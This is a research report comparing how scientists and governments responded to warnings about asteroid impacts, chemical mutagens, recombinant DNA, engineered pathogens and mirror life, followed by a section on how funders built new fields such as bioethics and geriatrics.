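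Many palaeontologists resisted the idea that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. They thought the fossils showed a gradual decline, or they blamed volcanoes, and Luis Alvarez made the dispute worse by comparing them to stamp collectors. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age, roughly 180 kilometres wide, at Chicxulub in Mexico, and most scientists accepted that the impact had happened. The dispute probably did little to delay asteroid surveys, because the astronomers who would do the searching didn't need to know what had killed the dinosaurs to see that large asteroids cross the Earth's orbit.

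Astronomers had a different problem, which they called the "giggle factor". Officials and journalists laughed at the idea of rocks from space ending civilisation, because it sounded like science fiction and nobody had a reliable record of an asteroid killing anyone. It didn't help that astronomers named their proposed search "Spaceguard", after a project in one of Arthur C. Clarke's novels. Ridicule was harder to deal with than the palaeontologists' objections, because astronomers could give a better estimate to critics who disputed the first one, but officials who were afraid of looking silly might never ask for an estimate.

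NASA paid for the first major asteroid search in 1973, seven years before the Alvarez paper, according to The Space Review. A NASA workshop discussed the danger in 1981 but never formally published its report. After an asteroid passed within about 700,000 kilometres of the Earth in 1989, Congress asked NASA for a plan. *History and Current Programs*, a chapter of the resulting 1992 Spaceguard report, reported that the worldwide search still had fewer than a dozen full-time workers.

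The report's authors had a good argument because they could calculate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. They could count craters on the Moon, where rocks brought back by astronauts gave the ages of the surfaces, and they could estimate from telescope searches how many asteroids cross the Earth's orbit. The two methods roughly agreed. NASA OIG's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards*, a report by the agency's inspector general, says that objects more than a mile wide strike only once every several hundred thousand years. If *T* is the average number of years between impacts, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

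*P* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

With *T* = 500,000, the chance in a century is about 1 in 5,000. If such an impact killed a quarter of the 5.6 billion people alive in 1994, the average toll would be 2,800 deaths a year, more than airline crashes caused in a typical year. An official could therefore compare asteroids with dangers that governments already spent money on. But the average is slightly misleading, since the actual toll is zero in almost every year. An official who expects to be in office for four years can ignore the danger, and almost certainly no impact will happen in that time.

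The task was also unusually well defined. Asteroids follow predictable orbits, so astronomers who find and track one can say whether it will hit the Earth in the next century. NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report* estimated that about 2,000 asteroids wider than one kilometre come near the Earth, and that astronomers had found only about 7% of them. Astronomers could therefore tell politicians how much of the work remained, which researchers can rarely do. The 1992 report had already said that a survey could find most of these objects within a decade.

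Even so, NASA didn't build the network of telescopes that the report proposed. In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* credits the collision with much of the impetus for the agency's later programme. Also in 1994, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA to catalogue the large near-Earth objects within ten years, but NASA didn't adopt the goal of finding 90% of them in a decade until 1998. That summer it set up its survey programme and an office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to work on the data, according to JPL's *Twenty Years of Tracking Near Earth Objects*. Universities ran most of the survey's telescopes.

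NASA reached the 90% goal at the end of 2010, two years late, helped by later estimates that there were only about half as many large asteroids as first thought. By then Congress had set a harder target, 90% of all objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for it. Astronomers had located only 40% of these by January 2019 (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search until the late 2000s, according to The Space Review. The budget then grew more than fortyfold in ten years. NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, and part of the new money paid for DART, a spacecraft that changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing into it in 2022.

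### Chemical mutagens

*Chemical Consequences* (Frickel 2004) is the main history of this case, written by a sociologist who helped develop the theory of scientific/intellectual movements. It begins in 1941, when Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson discovered in Edinburgh that mustard gas causes mutations. For the next two decades, geneticists used such chemicals as research tools. They could damage a gene and see what changed to learn what the gene did.

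A few scientists saw the danger of chemical mutagens early. In 1950 Joshua Lederberg wrote to his fellow geneticist Hermann Muller that chemicals might be as great a problem as the careless use of radiation, and in 1955 he published his concern in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Mutations in eggs and sperm can pass down for generations, so people who ate, breathed or handled mutagens could be harming their descendants without feeling ill. Peter Alexander, a chemist who worked on cancer therapy in London, complained in 1960 that nobody was searching for mutagens systematically.

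Most geneticists were unmoved. At a conference in Princeton that year, the pharmacologist Avram Goldstein suggested that caffeine might be an important human mutagen. The microbiologist Sol Goodgal objected that speakers had said too much on "too few facts". Lederberg replied that nobody would do anything until at least some scientists became excited. Both had a point, because funders wanted evidence of harm before they would pay for tests, which were the only way to get that evidence.

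Frickel rejects three obvious explanations for why geneticists didn't organise sooner. He shows that the main facts were common knowledge in genetics by about 1955, so the delay wasn't due to ignorance. Papers on milder mutagens such as caffeine had appeared by 1950, which counts against the idea that geneticists thought only highly poisonous chemicals caused mutations. Work on chemicals also grew in the same laboratories as research on radiation, so radiation research didn't take all the money and talent.

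His own explanation is that nobody had a reason to treat mutagens as a shared problem. Each laboratory picked the chemicals that suited its flies, fungi or bacteria, and rarely compared results with others. Institutions also turned the early advocates away. Around 1964 Alexander Hollaender, who ran the biology division of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, tried to start a programme on chemical mutagens, but his funder, the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted research on radiation. Hollaender then tried universities, chemical companies and two scientific societies without success. In 1966 a group of advisers to the National Institutes of Health wrote a report on the danger, but the director twice declined to publish it. The group's chair, James Crow, published it in a magazine in 1968.

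Research on chemical mutagens grew when government laboratories needed new work. By 1965 Oak Ridge teams were doing some experiments on chemical mutagens, partly with money for cancer research. After Congress restricted the Atomic Energy Commission's budget from 1967, Oak Ridge looked for more outside money. Non-nuclear work rose from almost none of its research in 1961 to 14% in 1969. Public concern about pollution, which had grown since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in 1962, made environmental health an attractive choice. In 1969 Oak Ridge started a joint programme on chemical mutagens with one of the National Institutes of Health.

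In the same year, Hollaender and his colleagues founded the Environmental Mutagen Society. Hollaender had by then stepped down as director, and Oak Ridge was in effect paying him to organise scientists. Membership rose from 87 in June 1969 to 452 a year later. Frickel counts fewer than two relevant conferences, workshops or similar events a year between 1964 and 1968, then 12 in 1969 and an average of 13 a year until 1976. In the journal *Mutation Research*, index entries on chemicals rose from about 18 per volume in 1968 to 120 in 1972, while those on radiation rose only from about 23 to 28.

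The founders made the society easy to join. Dues were $10 a year, and members didn't need a degree in genetics. No university department taught the subject, so the society ran short courses on how to test for mutagens. It also courted industry, and by the end of 1969 about 16% of its members worked in company laboratories. Hollaender expected companies to resist regulation less if they had taken part from the start. The society was much more careful with environmental groups, offering them information but no formal ties, because it wanted to look impartial to companies and agencies. A Japanese sister society complained in 1972 that being linked with left-wing criticism of the government had held it back.

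A cheap test then made chemical mutagens much easier to study. The biochemist Bruce Ames used *Salmonella* bacteria with a damaged gene that left them unable to make histidine, a nutrient they need to grow. A researcher spreads the bacteria on a plate with almost no histidine and adds the suspect chemical, along with liver extract to imitate how the body might change it. Some mutations repair the gene, and each repaired bacterium grows into a visible colony. More colonies than usual mean the chemical is a mutagen. The test took two or three days, whereas one standard test on mice took two or three months and was very expensive.

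Ames published the Ames test in the early 1970s, after the society had formed, so it can't have started the movement, but it probably helped the field to last. In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which let the Environmental Protection Agency require companies to test for mutations, among other effects. Companies now needed genetic toxicologists, as the field's members had come to call themselves.

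Ames also shifted the field away from its founders' purpose. In 1973 he and his colleagues argued that cancer-causing chemicals are mutagens, and laboratories began to use mutation tests mainly to screen for cancer risks. Lederberg and Muller had worried about the genes of future generations. Frickel finds that this concern gradually became less prominent, and that the long-term monitoring of human populations that Crow's group had recommended made little progress. Muller had complained in 1950 that cancer funding was making mutation research a "tail to the cancer kite". According to Distillations, a history of science podcast, Ames later decided that fears about chemicals were overblown.

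### Why the speeds differed

| Marker of uptake | Ozone loss | Asteroid impacts | Chemical mutagens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published technical warning | 1974 | 1980 | 1955 |
| First dedicated grant or programme | NASA programme, 1975 (1 year) | NASA programme, 1998 (18 years) | Oak Ridge programme, 1969 (14 years) |
| First lasting institution | Treaty panels, 1987 (13 years) | Office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 1998 (18 years) | Environmental Mutagen Society, 1969 (14 years) |

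Several of these dates are debatable. If the 1973 asteroid search counts as dedicated funding, that funding came seven years before the warning. The asteroid lag would be 6 years instead of 18 if measured from the Spaceguard report. Ozone research took almost as long as genetic toxicology to get its first lasting institution, but ozone scientists had less need of a new one because they had had an international commission since 1948 and already had jobs in chemistry and meteorology departments.

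Testability best explains how quickly scientists agreed. Rowland and Molina named a substance, a reaction and a by-product that anyone with the right instrument could look for. Nuclear winter researchers also had an established discipline and early official interest, but they couldn't directly measure the smoke from a burning city, and their central dispute has lasted forty years. With mutagens, scientists could test a chemical on bacteria but couldn't show what it did to people, and Frickel says they were no closer to doing so in 1968 than in 1960. The asteroid case shows the limits of this explanation, because astronomers could estimate the risk long before they had the money to reduce it.

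Low cost didn't lead to quick funding either. Ozone research required satellites, balloons and high-altitude aircraft, and was probably by far the most expensive of the three. Asteroid searches cost so little that NASA could have funded them from almost any budget, yet they took the longest to get funded. Low cost seems to help only after someone in government has decided that the task is part of their job.

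An agency's willingness to study a danger can depend on its own interests and troubles, even ones that have nothing to do with the danger. The best evidence is that NASA responded differently to ozone and asteroids, although it brought many of the same skills to both. Ozone research suited NASA because Congress had ordered it and the shuttle gave the agency a reason of its own to care. An asteroid survey offered little to NASA's scientists, who preferred studying a few asteroids closely to listing hundreds. Oak Ridge likewise gave chemical mutagens a programme of their own only when its nuclear budget was under pressure. Allen (2005), who reviewed Frickel's book, also lists new money and new government interest among the things that helped the geneticists.

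A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that makes a risk seem real to scientists, funders or the public. The ozone hole and the comet were both focusing events. NASA's ozone programme was already ten years old when the hole appeared, so the hole can't explain the uptake, though it probably made governments more willing to sign a strong treaty. The comet came before NASA's asteroid programme and seems to have reduced ridicule of the asteroid risk, but NASA took another four years to act. Geneticists took up chemical mutagens without a comparable event, founding their society a year before the first Earth Day in 1970.

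Observing both events also depended on earlier research. British scientists noticed the hole because they had measured ozone at the same Antarctic station since the 1950s. Carolyn Shoemaker, Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy found their comet during a search for asteroids and comets that pass near the Earth. Without these small projects, the hole might have gone unnoticed for longer, and few telescopes would have been pointing at Jupiter when the comet hit it in July 1994.

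Ozone researchers got funding first even though they faced the richest and most determined opponents. Those opponents wanted to delay regulation, and calling for more research was a good way to do it. Ridicule and indifference delayed the asteroid surveys and the work on mutagens for much longer, since people who don't take a claim seriously see no need to test it. Three cases can't establish a rule, though, and the ozone claim was also the easiest to check.

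## How did biologists respond to the risks of engineered organisms?

Biologists have been quicker to restrict dangerous experiments than to study the dangers. In 1974 they paused some work on recombinant DNA, about a year after colleagues first raised concerns, and the US government had safety guidelines by 1976. Research on deliberate biological attacks later became a field, helped by a great deal of funding after the anthrax letters of 2001, but no comparable field developed around laboratory accidents. The latest warning, published in December 2024, is about organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The United States barred federal funding for creating these organisms in July 2026, when scientists had barely begun to test how dangerous they would be.

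### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources. Bacteria that carry it can make useful substances such as human insulin. In June 1973, biologists at a conference on nucleic acids worried that some of these bacteria might also make people ill, and Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll set out the concern in a letter. The National Academy of Sciences responded by asking Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to chair a committee of leading researchers in the new field.

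The committee met at MIT in April 1974. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* lists its three recommendations: a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and an international meeting. The halt covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Time's *Doomsday* compared it to a 1939 appeal by a few physicists, who asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. The committee's letter appeared in *Science* in July, and many scientists protested. But everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

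In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should happen next. They had little data on the hazards. Despite objections from some prominent participants, they concluded that the research should resume under strict rules. Experiments suspected of being more dangerous would need more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. NIH issued guidelines along these lines in 1976, two years after Berg's letter and three years after Singer and Söll's.

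Biologists could move this quickly because the technique was new, so few laboratories used it, and the people who called for the pause were among its leading users. They also had good reasons to settle the matter quickly, since an indefinite pause would have hurt them far more than guidelines did. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

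Some biologists still thought the precautions were too restrictive. James Watson, who had helped write the 1974 letter, later complained that his colleagues were holding up research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh also quotes Watson's claim that he would rather eat a common laboratory strain of bacteria carrying recombinant DNA than be licked by a neighbour's dog.

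### Why no field of accident research followed

The NIH guidelines created more work for university safety officers and review committees, but gave universities little reason to create professorships for studying the hazards. Most of the biologists at Asilomar wanted to use recombinant DNA, and once they knew which precautions to take, they could go back to genetics. As the years passed without a known disaster, NIH relaxed the rules, and the case for studying the hazards grew weaker.

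The NIH guidelines specified how laboratories should contain their organisms. Unlike the law that kept genetic toxicologists employed, the guidelines did not create steady demand for new measurements of how often containment fails.

Data on laboratory accidents are still scarce. In a 2025 workshop talk included in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale said that estimates of the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory accident have wide margins of error because there are so few data. He added that nobody knows whether laboratories have reported all their accidents. Half a century after Asilomar, researchers still can't say precisely how large this risk is, which is one of the first things a regulator would ask.

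### What the Asilomar meeting left out

The 1975 Asilomar meeting dealt with harm that researchers might cause by mistake. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), says the discussion was about "the means, not the ends" and excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. GMWatch opposes genetically modified crops and has an interest in making Asilomar look bad, but other accounts describe a similarly narrow purpose. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia, for example, says the participants met to manage the risk of creating dangerous organisms unintentionally.

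The public was also mostly absent. According to Time, the attendees were 134 scientists, a handful of lawyers and 18 reporters. The public had no vote on rules meant to protect them. Some states and cities responded by restricting or banning certain experiments before the federal government regulated them.

The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists agree. They could use their own expertise to discuss bacteria and laboratory containment, whereas they might have argued for years about genetically modifying people. But the narrow agenda also left no field clearly responsible for deliberate misuse. Bioethics, a separate field, took up most of the ethical questions, and few academic biologists thought preventing attacks was part of their job.

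In February 2025, more than 300 people attended an anniversary meeting at Asilomar called "The Spirit of Asilomar". The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* describes a broader group and a longer agenda than the original meeting had, with topics including biological weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. The participants drafted statements called "entreaties". Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains that at least 30 participants had to sign an entreaty for the organisers to publish it, and 27 entreaties passed.

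Despite the wider agenda, campaigners and some academics in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) denied that the meeting had any democratic right to propose policy, and said that scientists must not regulate themselves. An entreaty also binds nobody, including the people who sign it, so it is a much weaker result than that of the first meeting in 1975, which led to rules that NIH attached to its grants.

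### Biosecurity before and after the anthrax letters

Biosafety means preventing accidental infections and releases, while biosecurity mainly means preventing people from using organisms to do harm and preparing in case they do. In 1998 D. A. Henderson, an epidemiologist who had led the global campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a centre for civilian biodefence at Johns Hopkins University. The centre gave the subject a base in a leading school of public health while most Americans still thought of germ warfare as a military problem.

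In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and two US senators, and five people died. Within a few years, federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from several hundred million dollars a year to several billion, though the exact totals depend on which programmes are counted.

The anthrax letters affected funding much faster than two other focusing events, the ozone hole and the comet that hit Jupiter. The letters killed people, some reached the offices of the politicians who approve budgets, and specialists had proposals ready. But they came only weeks after the attacks of 11 September, when Congress was willing to spend heavily on almost any defence against terrorism, so the letters alone might have brought in much less money.

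Much of the new money went to vaccines, drugs, laboratories and preparations by health departments, so the total overstates how much research there was on preventing biological catastrophes. Alexander Titus, a member of a US national commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that biosecurity has always had too few resources compared with missile defence. He could be right despite the new spending, because the government can spend billions on preparing for anthrax while few academics study worse threats.

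Academic institutions developed after funding became available. In 2003 the field got a journal, *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, now called *Health Security*. In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published a report on how to keep biological research from helping attackers. The report listed kinds of experiments that biologists should submit for review before starting them, and it proposed a national advisory board on the problem. That same year, 29 years after Asilomar, the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a standing body on the misuse of biological research.

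### Bird flu and COVID-19

The board faced its hardest test in 2011, when two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers wanted to know whether bird flu could evolve this ability in nature. Doctors had reported the first human infection with H5N1 bird flu in 1997. About half of the people known to have caught it had died, compared with fewer than 1% for seasonal flu, but it rarely spread from one person to another.

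The US government discovered what the researchers had done only when they submitted their papers for publication. The board at first recommended that journals publish the general finding and give the exact details only to people who needed them. The researchers revised their papers, and after talking to them, the journals and health authorities, the board recommended publishing both papers.

Imperiale, who was on the board, stresses that the dispute was limited to one kind of experiment and a small number of specialists. But it also exposed a flaw in how such experiments were reviewed. The Fink report had called for review before they began, but the board was judging them after they had finished. Since the viruses already existed, the board could control only the information.

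In 2014 NIH stopped funding some experiments on flu viruses and coronaviruses, and it lifted the ban three years later. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological security at King's College London, told Zadeh that "a whole bunch of things got published" at once, as if the work had continued in the background. If she is right, the 2014 pause stopped much less of the work it covered than the 1974 pause did. Researchers had called for the 1974 pause themselves, while NIH imposed the later one on people who mostly believed their work would help prevent pandemics.

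COVID-19 brought the argument to a much larger audience. Some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan and that researchers there had altered it. Imperiale says there is no credible evidence that anyone altered it genetically. He also thinks people in the debate stopped distinguishing between kinds of experiments. "Gain of function" can mean making a virus more dangerous, but biologists also use the term for routine work such as getting bacteria to produce a protein. The pandemic increased the demand for rules but seems to have made it harder to agree on what they should cover.

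The latest result is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved in July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An independent board makes recommendations on projects that might fall under the ban, ideally within 90 days. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such research can lose access to federal life-science funds for up to five years. Specialists in infectious disease and biosafety warn in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The ban may well reduce research on dangerous viruses, including some that biosecurity researchers would want.

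### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror life organism would have all of these molecules reversed. None exists, and most experts think one is 10 to 30 years away.

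In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned in *Science* about the risks of mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). A 299-page technical report gave the evidence. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect bacteria and the small animals that eat them might miss it too, and most antibiotics would probably not work. If a mirror bacterium escaped, it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and there would be no practical way to remove it from the environment.

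Much depends on whether mirror bacteria would survive outside a laboratory. Suppose that they divide at a rate *b* and die at a rate *d*. Their number after a time *t* is then

*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub> *e*<sup>(*b*−*d*)*t*</sup>,

where *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number at the start. Mirror bacteria could use only some of the nutrients around them, so *b* would be low. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, told Zadeh that they could still multiply because so little would kill them. With invented rates of *b* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.05 a day, the population would double about every two weeks. If *d* were 0.12, it would die out. Both sides accept that mirror bacteria would grow slowly, and they disagree about whether *b* would exceed *d*. Nobody has measured either rate.

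As early as 1992, *Science* published a warning that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life" (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). The warning had little visible effect. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, towards designing and "safely" deploying mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Funders in China and Europe also supported such research.

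That same year, Open Philanthropy began paying the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biosecurity, including the risks of mirror life. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in the foundation's biosecurity group had suggested the subject. Counting from 1992, the first funding for research on the danger therefore took about 27 years, and a warning that many biologists noticed took 32. If the count starts in 2024 instead, biologists seem to have responded almost immediately.

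### Why did people who wanted to build it join the warning?

Some of the 38 had spent years working towards a mirror cell. Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, was on the team that received the 2019 grants. She told Zadeh that nobody ordered her to stop and that she changed her mind gradually.

The most direct explanation is that synthetic biologists, who seldom study immune systems or ecology, consulted people who do. Immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity specialists, including Thomas Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre, helped write the paper. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov told AAI (2025), a society of immunologists, that an escape "could be devastating for the entire world". A warning from a leading immunologist gives an engineer a better reason to stop than an open letter from strangers does.

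The biologists also had relatively little to lose. Mirror life was at least ten years away, and no product depended on it. Adamala had wanted to build a mirror cell mainly to show that biologists understood every step of making a living one, and she could pursue that goal with cells of normal handedness. "Confronting risks of mirror life", the paper in *Science*, also recommended that work on synthetic cells and on mirror molecules for medicine continue. Drugs made from mirror molecules may last longer because enzymes in the body can't easily break them down.

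This makes the episode less surprising, but the scientists still gave up a project that some of them had found exciting. Giving up something profitable would have been stronger evidence of restraint. There is also a survivorship problem, because the author list includes only people the analysis convinced and doesn't show how many others saw the same arguments and declined to sign.

### The objectors

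Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thinks mirror bacteria would fare badly because they would face fierce competition from natural organisms and couldn't use the same food. In his view, the people calling for a halt haven't addressed this seriously enough. He also doubts that it makes sense to restrict research over a danger he puts 25 years away, and asks whether anyone should have stopped the transistor because social media would one day harm teenagers. Titus calls mirror life a doomsday scenario that distracts from measurable biological threats.

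Ellington's point about survival is the strongest of these, because evidence could show he is right. Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist and one of the 38, replies that the group could be wrong but that nobody should want to take the risk. This is a reasonable argument against creating mirror bacteria, which would bring few benefits, but a much less convincing one against research on useful molecules that might one day make mirror bacteria easier to create.

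Most of the practical disagreement is about this earlier research. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has spent a decade working on a component that could greatly speed up the discovery of mirror drugs. Some who issued the warning think the component would also bring mirror life much closer. Zhu has warned in *Nature* against letting anxiety obscure how much is unknown. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, says in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that "we should not restrict research too early". Broad restrictions could affect both men's fields, though that doesn't make them wrong.

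The positions are closer than the headlines suggest. At the 2025 National Academies workshop, Ellington himself said that the component might be a red line. Evans, Callender and three colleagues (2025) argue in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* for agreed points at which scientists would stop and discuss whether to continue. Two of the five had also signed the *Science* paper. The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo told the workshop that such points need careful definition, citing a 2015 summit on human gene editing. Its organisers called for a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus" but never said what would count as one, and in her view the moratorium became a prohibition in disguise.

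### From warning to ban

Eleven of the *Science* authors form the advisory committee of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving supports. The fund was a partner in a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and asked the National Academies to hold their workshop that September. It also helped pay for a meeting of more than 125 people that two American universities hosted, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). Other meetings took place in Manchester and, in September 2026, in Singapore.

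A good deal of the activity in these two years depends on one fund, which makes it weaker evidence of rapid uptake. Zadeh links Coefficient Giving's interest to longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the welfare of future generations, and suggests that the dispute is partly about philosophy. That outlook may explain why somebody investigated mirror life before anyone was close to creating it, but it is not evidence about whether mirror bacteria would survive in soil. The fund also paid for a workshop at which its critics spoke.

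The news spread less well outside these circles. At a large synthetic biology gathering in Paris in October 2025, Zadeh watched a speaker poll the audience at the only session on mirror life. Most had barely heard of it, if at all, even though they had chosen to attend the talk.

Official bodies moved faster than the profession. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The US policy of July 2026 classes creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. It does so in a single footnote, which suggests officials found it easy to add mirror life to a ban they were already writing because of viruses. Without the long dispute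 over bird flu and COVID-19, the government might have taken years to produce a rule.

The ban has large gaps. It covers only federal money, and stopping privately funded work would need further legislation, according to the policy. No treaty forbids creating mirror life. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at the RAND Corporation urge US officials to start work on laws and treaties now because they take so long.

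### Three responses at three speeds

| Response | Recombinant DNA (warning in 1973) | Bird flu experiments (dispute from 2011) | Mirror life (warning in 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Pause on some experiments, 1974 (1 year) | Researchers revised their papers, 2012 (1 year) | Some would-be builders had already stopped (0 years) |
| Policy | NIH guidelines, 1976 (3 years) | NIH funding pause, 2014 (3 years) | US funding ban, 2026 (2 years) |
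| Research on the danger | No lasting field | Biosecurity centres and a journal already existed, but accident data are still scarce | A few small projects |

Self-regulation was quick in these cases because few people had to agree and most of them knew one another. It may get harder as a technique spreads, because thousands of companies and students would not keep a promise that a few dozen laboratories can. The 1974 pause came before recombinant DNA had become an industry.

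The policies also came quickly, mostly because they were conditions on grants, which an agency can change without waiting for a legislature. Laws have been much slower. In 2025, the United States still had no general law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Charo points out that funding conditions become less effective as the government pays for a smaller share of research.

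Research on the dangers needs money, posts and people willing to spend a career on it. Biosecurity research got these after an attack had killed people. Research on mirror life hasn't got them yet, and participants in the National Academies workshop said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test whether immune systems detect mirror molecules, which they could do without bringing mirror life any closer. His centre has published simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, and it will fund research on a list of further questions it has drawn up.

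The ban could make this research harder to fund, because officials may see little point in measuring the danger of something they have already prohibited. But they will need the results when someone asks them to lift the ban or to restrict useful work on mirror molecules.

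## What have founders and funders done that got a new field accepted or rejected?

New fields have done best when newcomers could start useful work at once and people outside the field wanted the results. Bioethics, geriatrics and conservation biology had both advantages. Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics had neither, and their advocates also offended the scientists whose help they needed. Most funders of the successful fields paid for ordinary things such as centres, fellowships and courses.

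### Muehlhauser's case studies

In 2017, Luke Muehlhauser wrote case studies for Coefficient Giving that compared several attempts to build fields. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on risks from advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. Choosing cases with good histories probably adds to the survivorship bias in his sample.

Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories. He looked at bioethics fairly thoroughly but planned to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. He warns that his impressions of the other fields are even more likely to be wrong than his account of bioethics.

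He found that the obvious methods often work, but fields grew in such different ways that founders can't treat those methods as a recipe. No foundation planned the rise in Americans' concern about pollution in the late 1960s. In Gallup polls, the share who wanted the government to pay more attention to dirty air and water went from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. The free-market economists around Friedrich Hayek did follow a plan, to win over academics first and politicians decades later. But their ideas also suited large companies, which could afford to promote them, so a field without rich beneficiaries might get much less from the same plan.

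### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, American doctors settled questions of medical ethics among themselves. Then heart transplants, kidney dialysis and reports of abusive experiments raised problems that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began to study these problems full-time and came to call themselves bioethicists.

In 1969 Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center in New York State, with funders including the Rockefellers and a federal humanities agency. They had planned for four or five staff and an annual budget under $500,000, but by 1980 the centre had 15 staff and a budget of nearly $1 million. It ran summer workshops, invited visiting scholars and published what became the leading bioethics journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate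 students within three years. The foundation also supported programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin. Muehlhauser estimates that all early funders together had given $10–20 million by the end of the 1970s.

Medical schools adopted ethics courses quickly. None of the 94 schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Counting from Henry Beecher's 1966 exposé of unethical experiments, the first lasting institution took 3 years to appear and regular teaching took at most 18.

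The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thinks that American doctors left a gap for the bioethicists to fill. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association let doctors interpret its ethical principles as they saw fit. When Congress and the courts wanted advice on ethics, the association had little to offer, while the bioethicists had been preparing for years. Congress set up a commission on experiments with human subjects in 1974, two years after newspapers revealed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, wrote most of the commission's best-known report while he and James Childress were writing a textbook. Medical schools hadn't required ethics courses before, so the textbook had hardly any rivals when they started to.

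Baker's comparison with Europe supports this explanation. Medical societies in Britain and the Netherlands kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there had less influence. But those countries also had different courts and health systems, so the comparison can't show that the gap was decisive.

Many leading doctors objected to bioethicists. Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told US senators in 1968 that an ethics commission would be "an insult to your doctors". His former teacher Owen Wangensteen said that "the fellow who holds the apple can peel it best". Their opposition did little damage because bioethicists didn't depend on surgeons for jobs or grants. John D. Rockefeller III had advised the founders of the Hastings Center to stay out of universities, so they didn't have to persuade a medical faculty.

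### Geriatrics, and law and economics

Geriatrics, the medicine of old age, already had journals, textbooks and professional societies when the John A. Hartford Foundation adopted it in the early 1980s, but it was small for a country whose largest generation would soon grow old. The foundation gave up nearly all its other work to concentrate on it. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million, an average of about $800,000. Even after adjusting for inflation, the total is larger than the early spending on bioethics.

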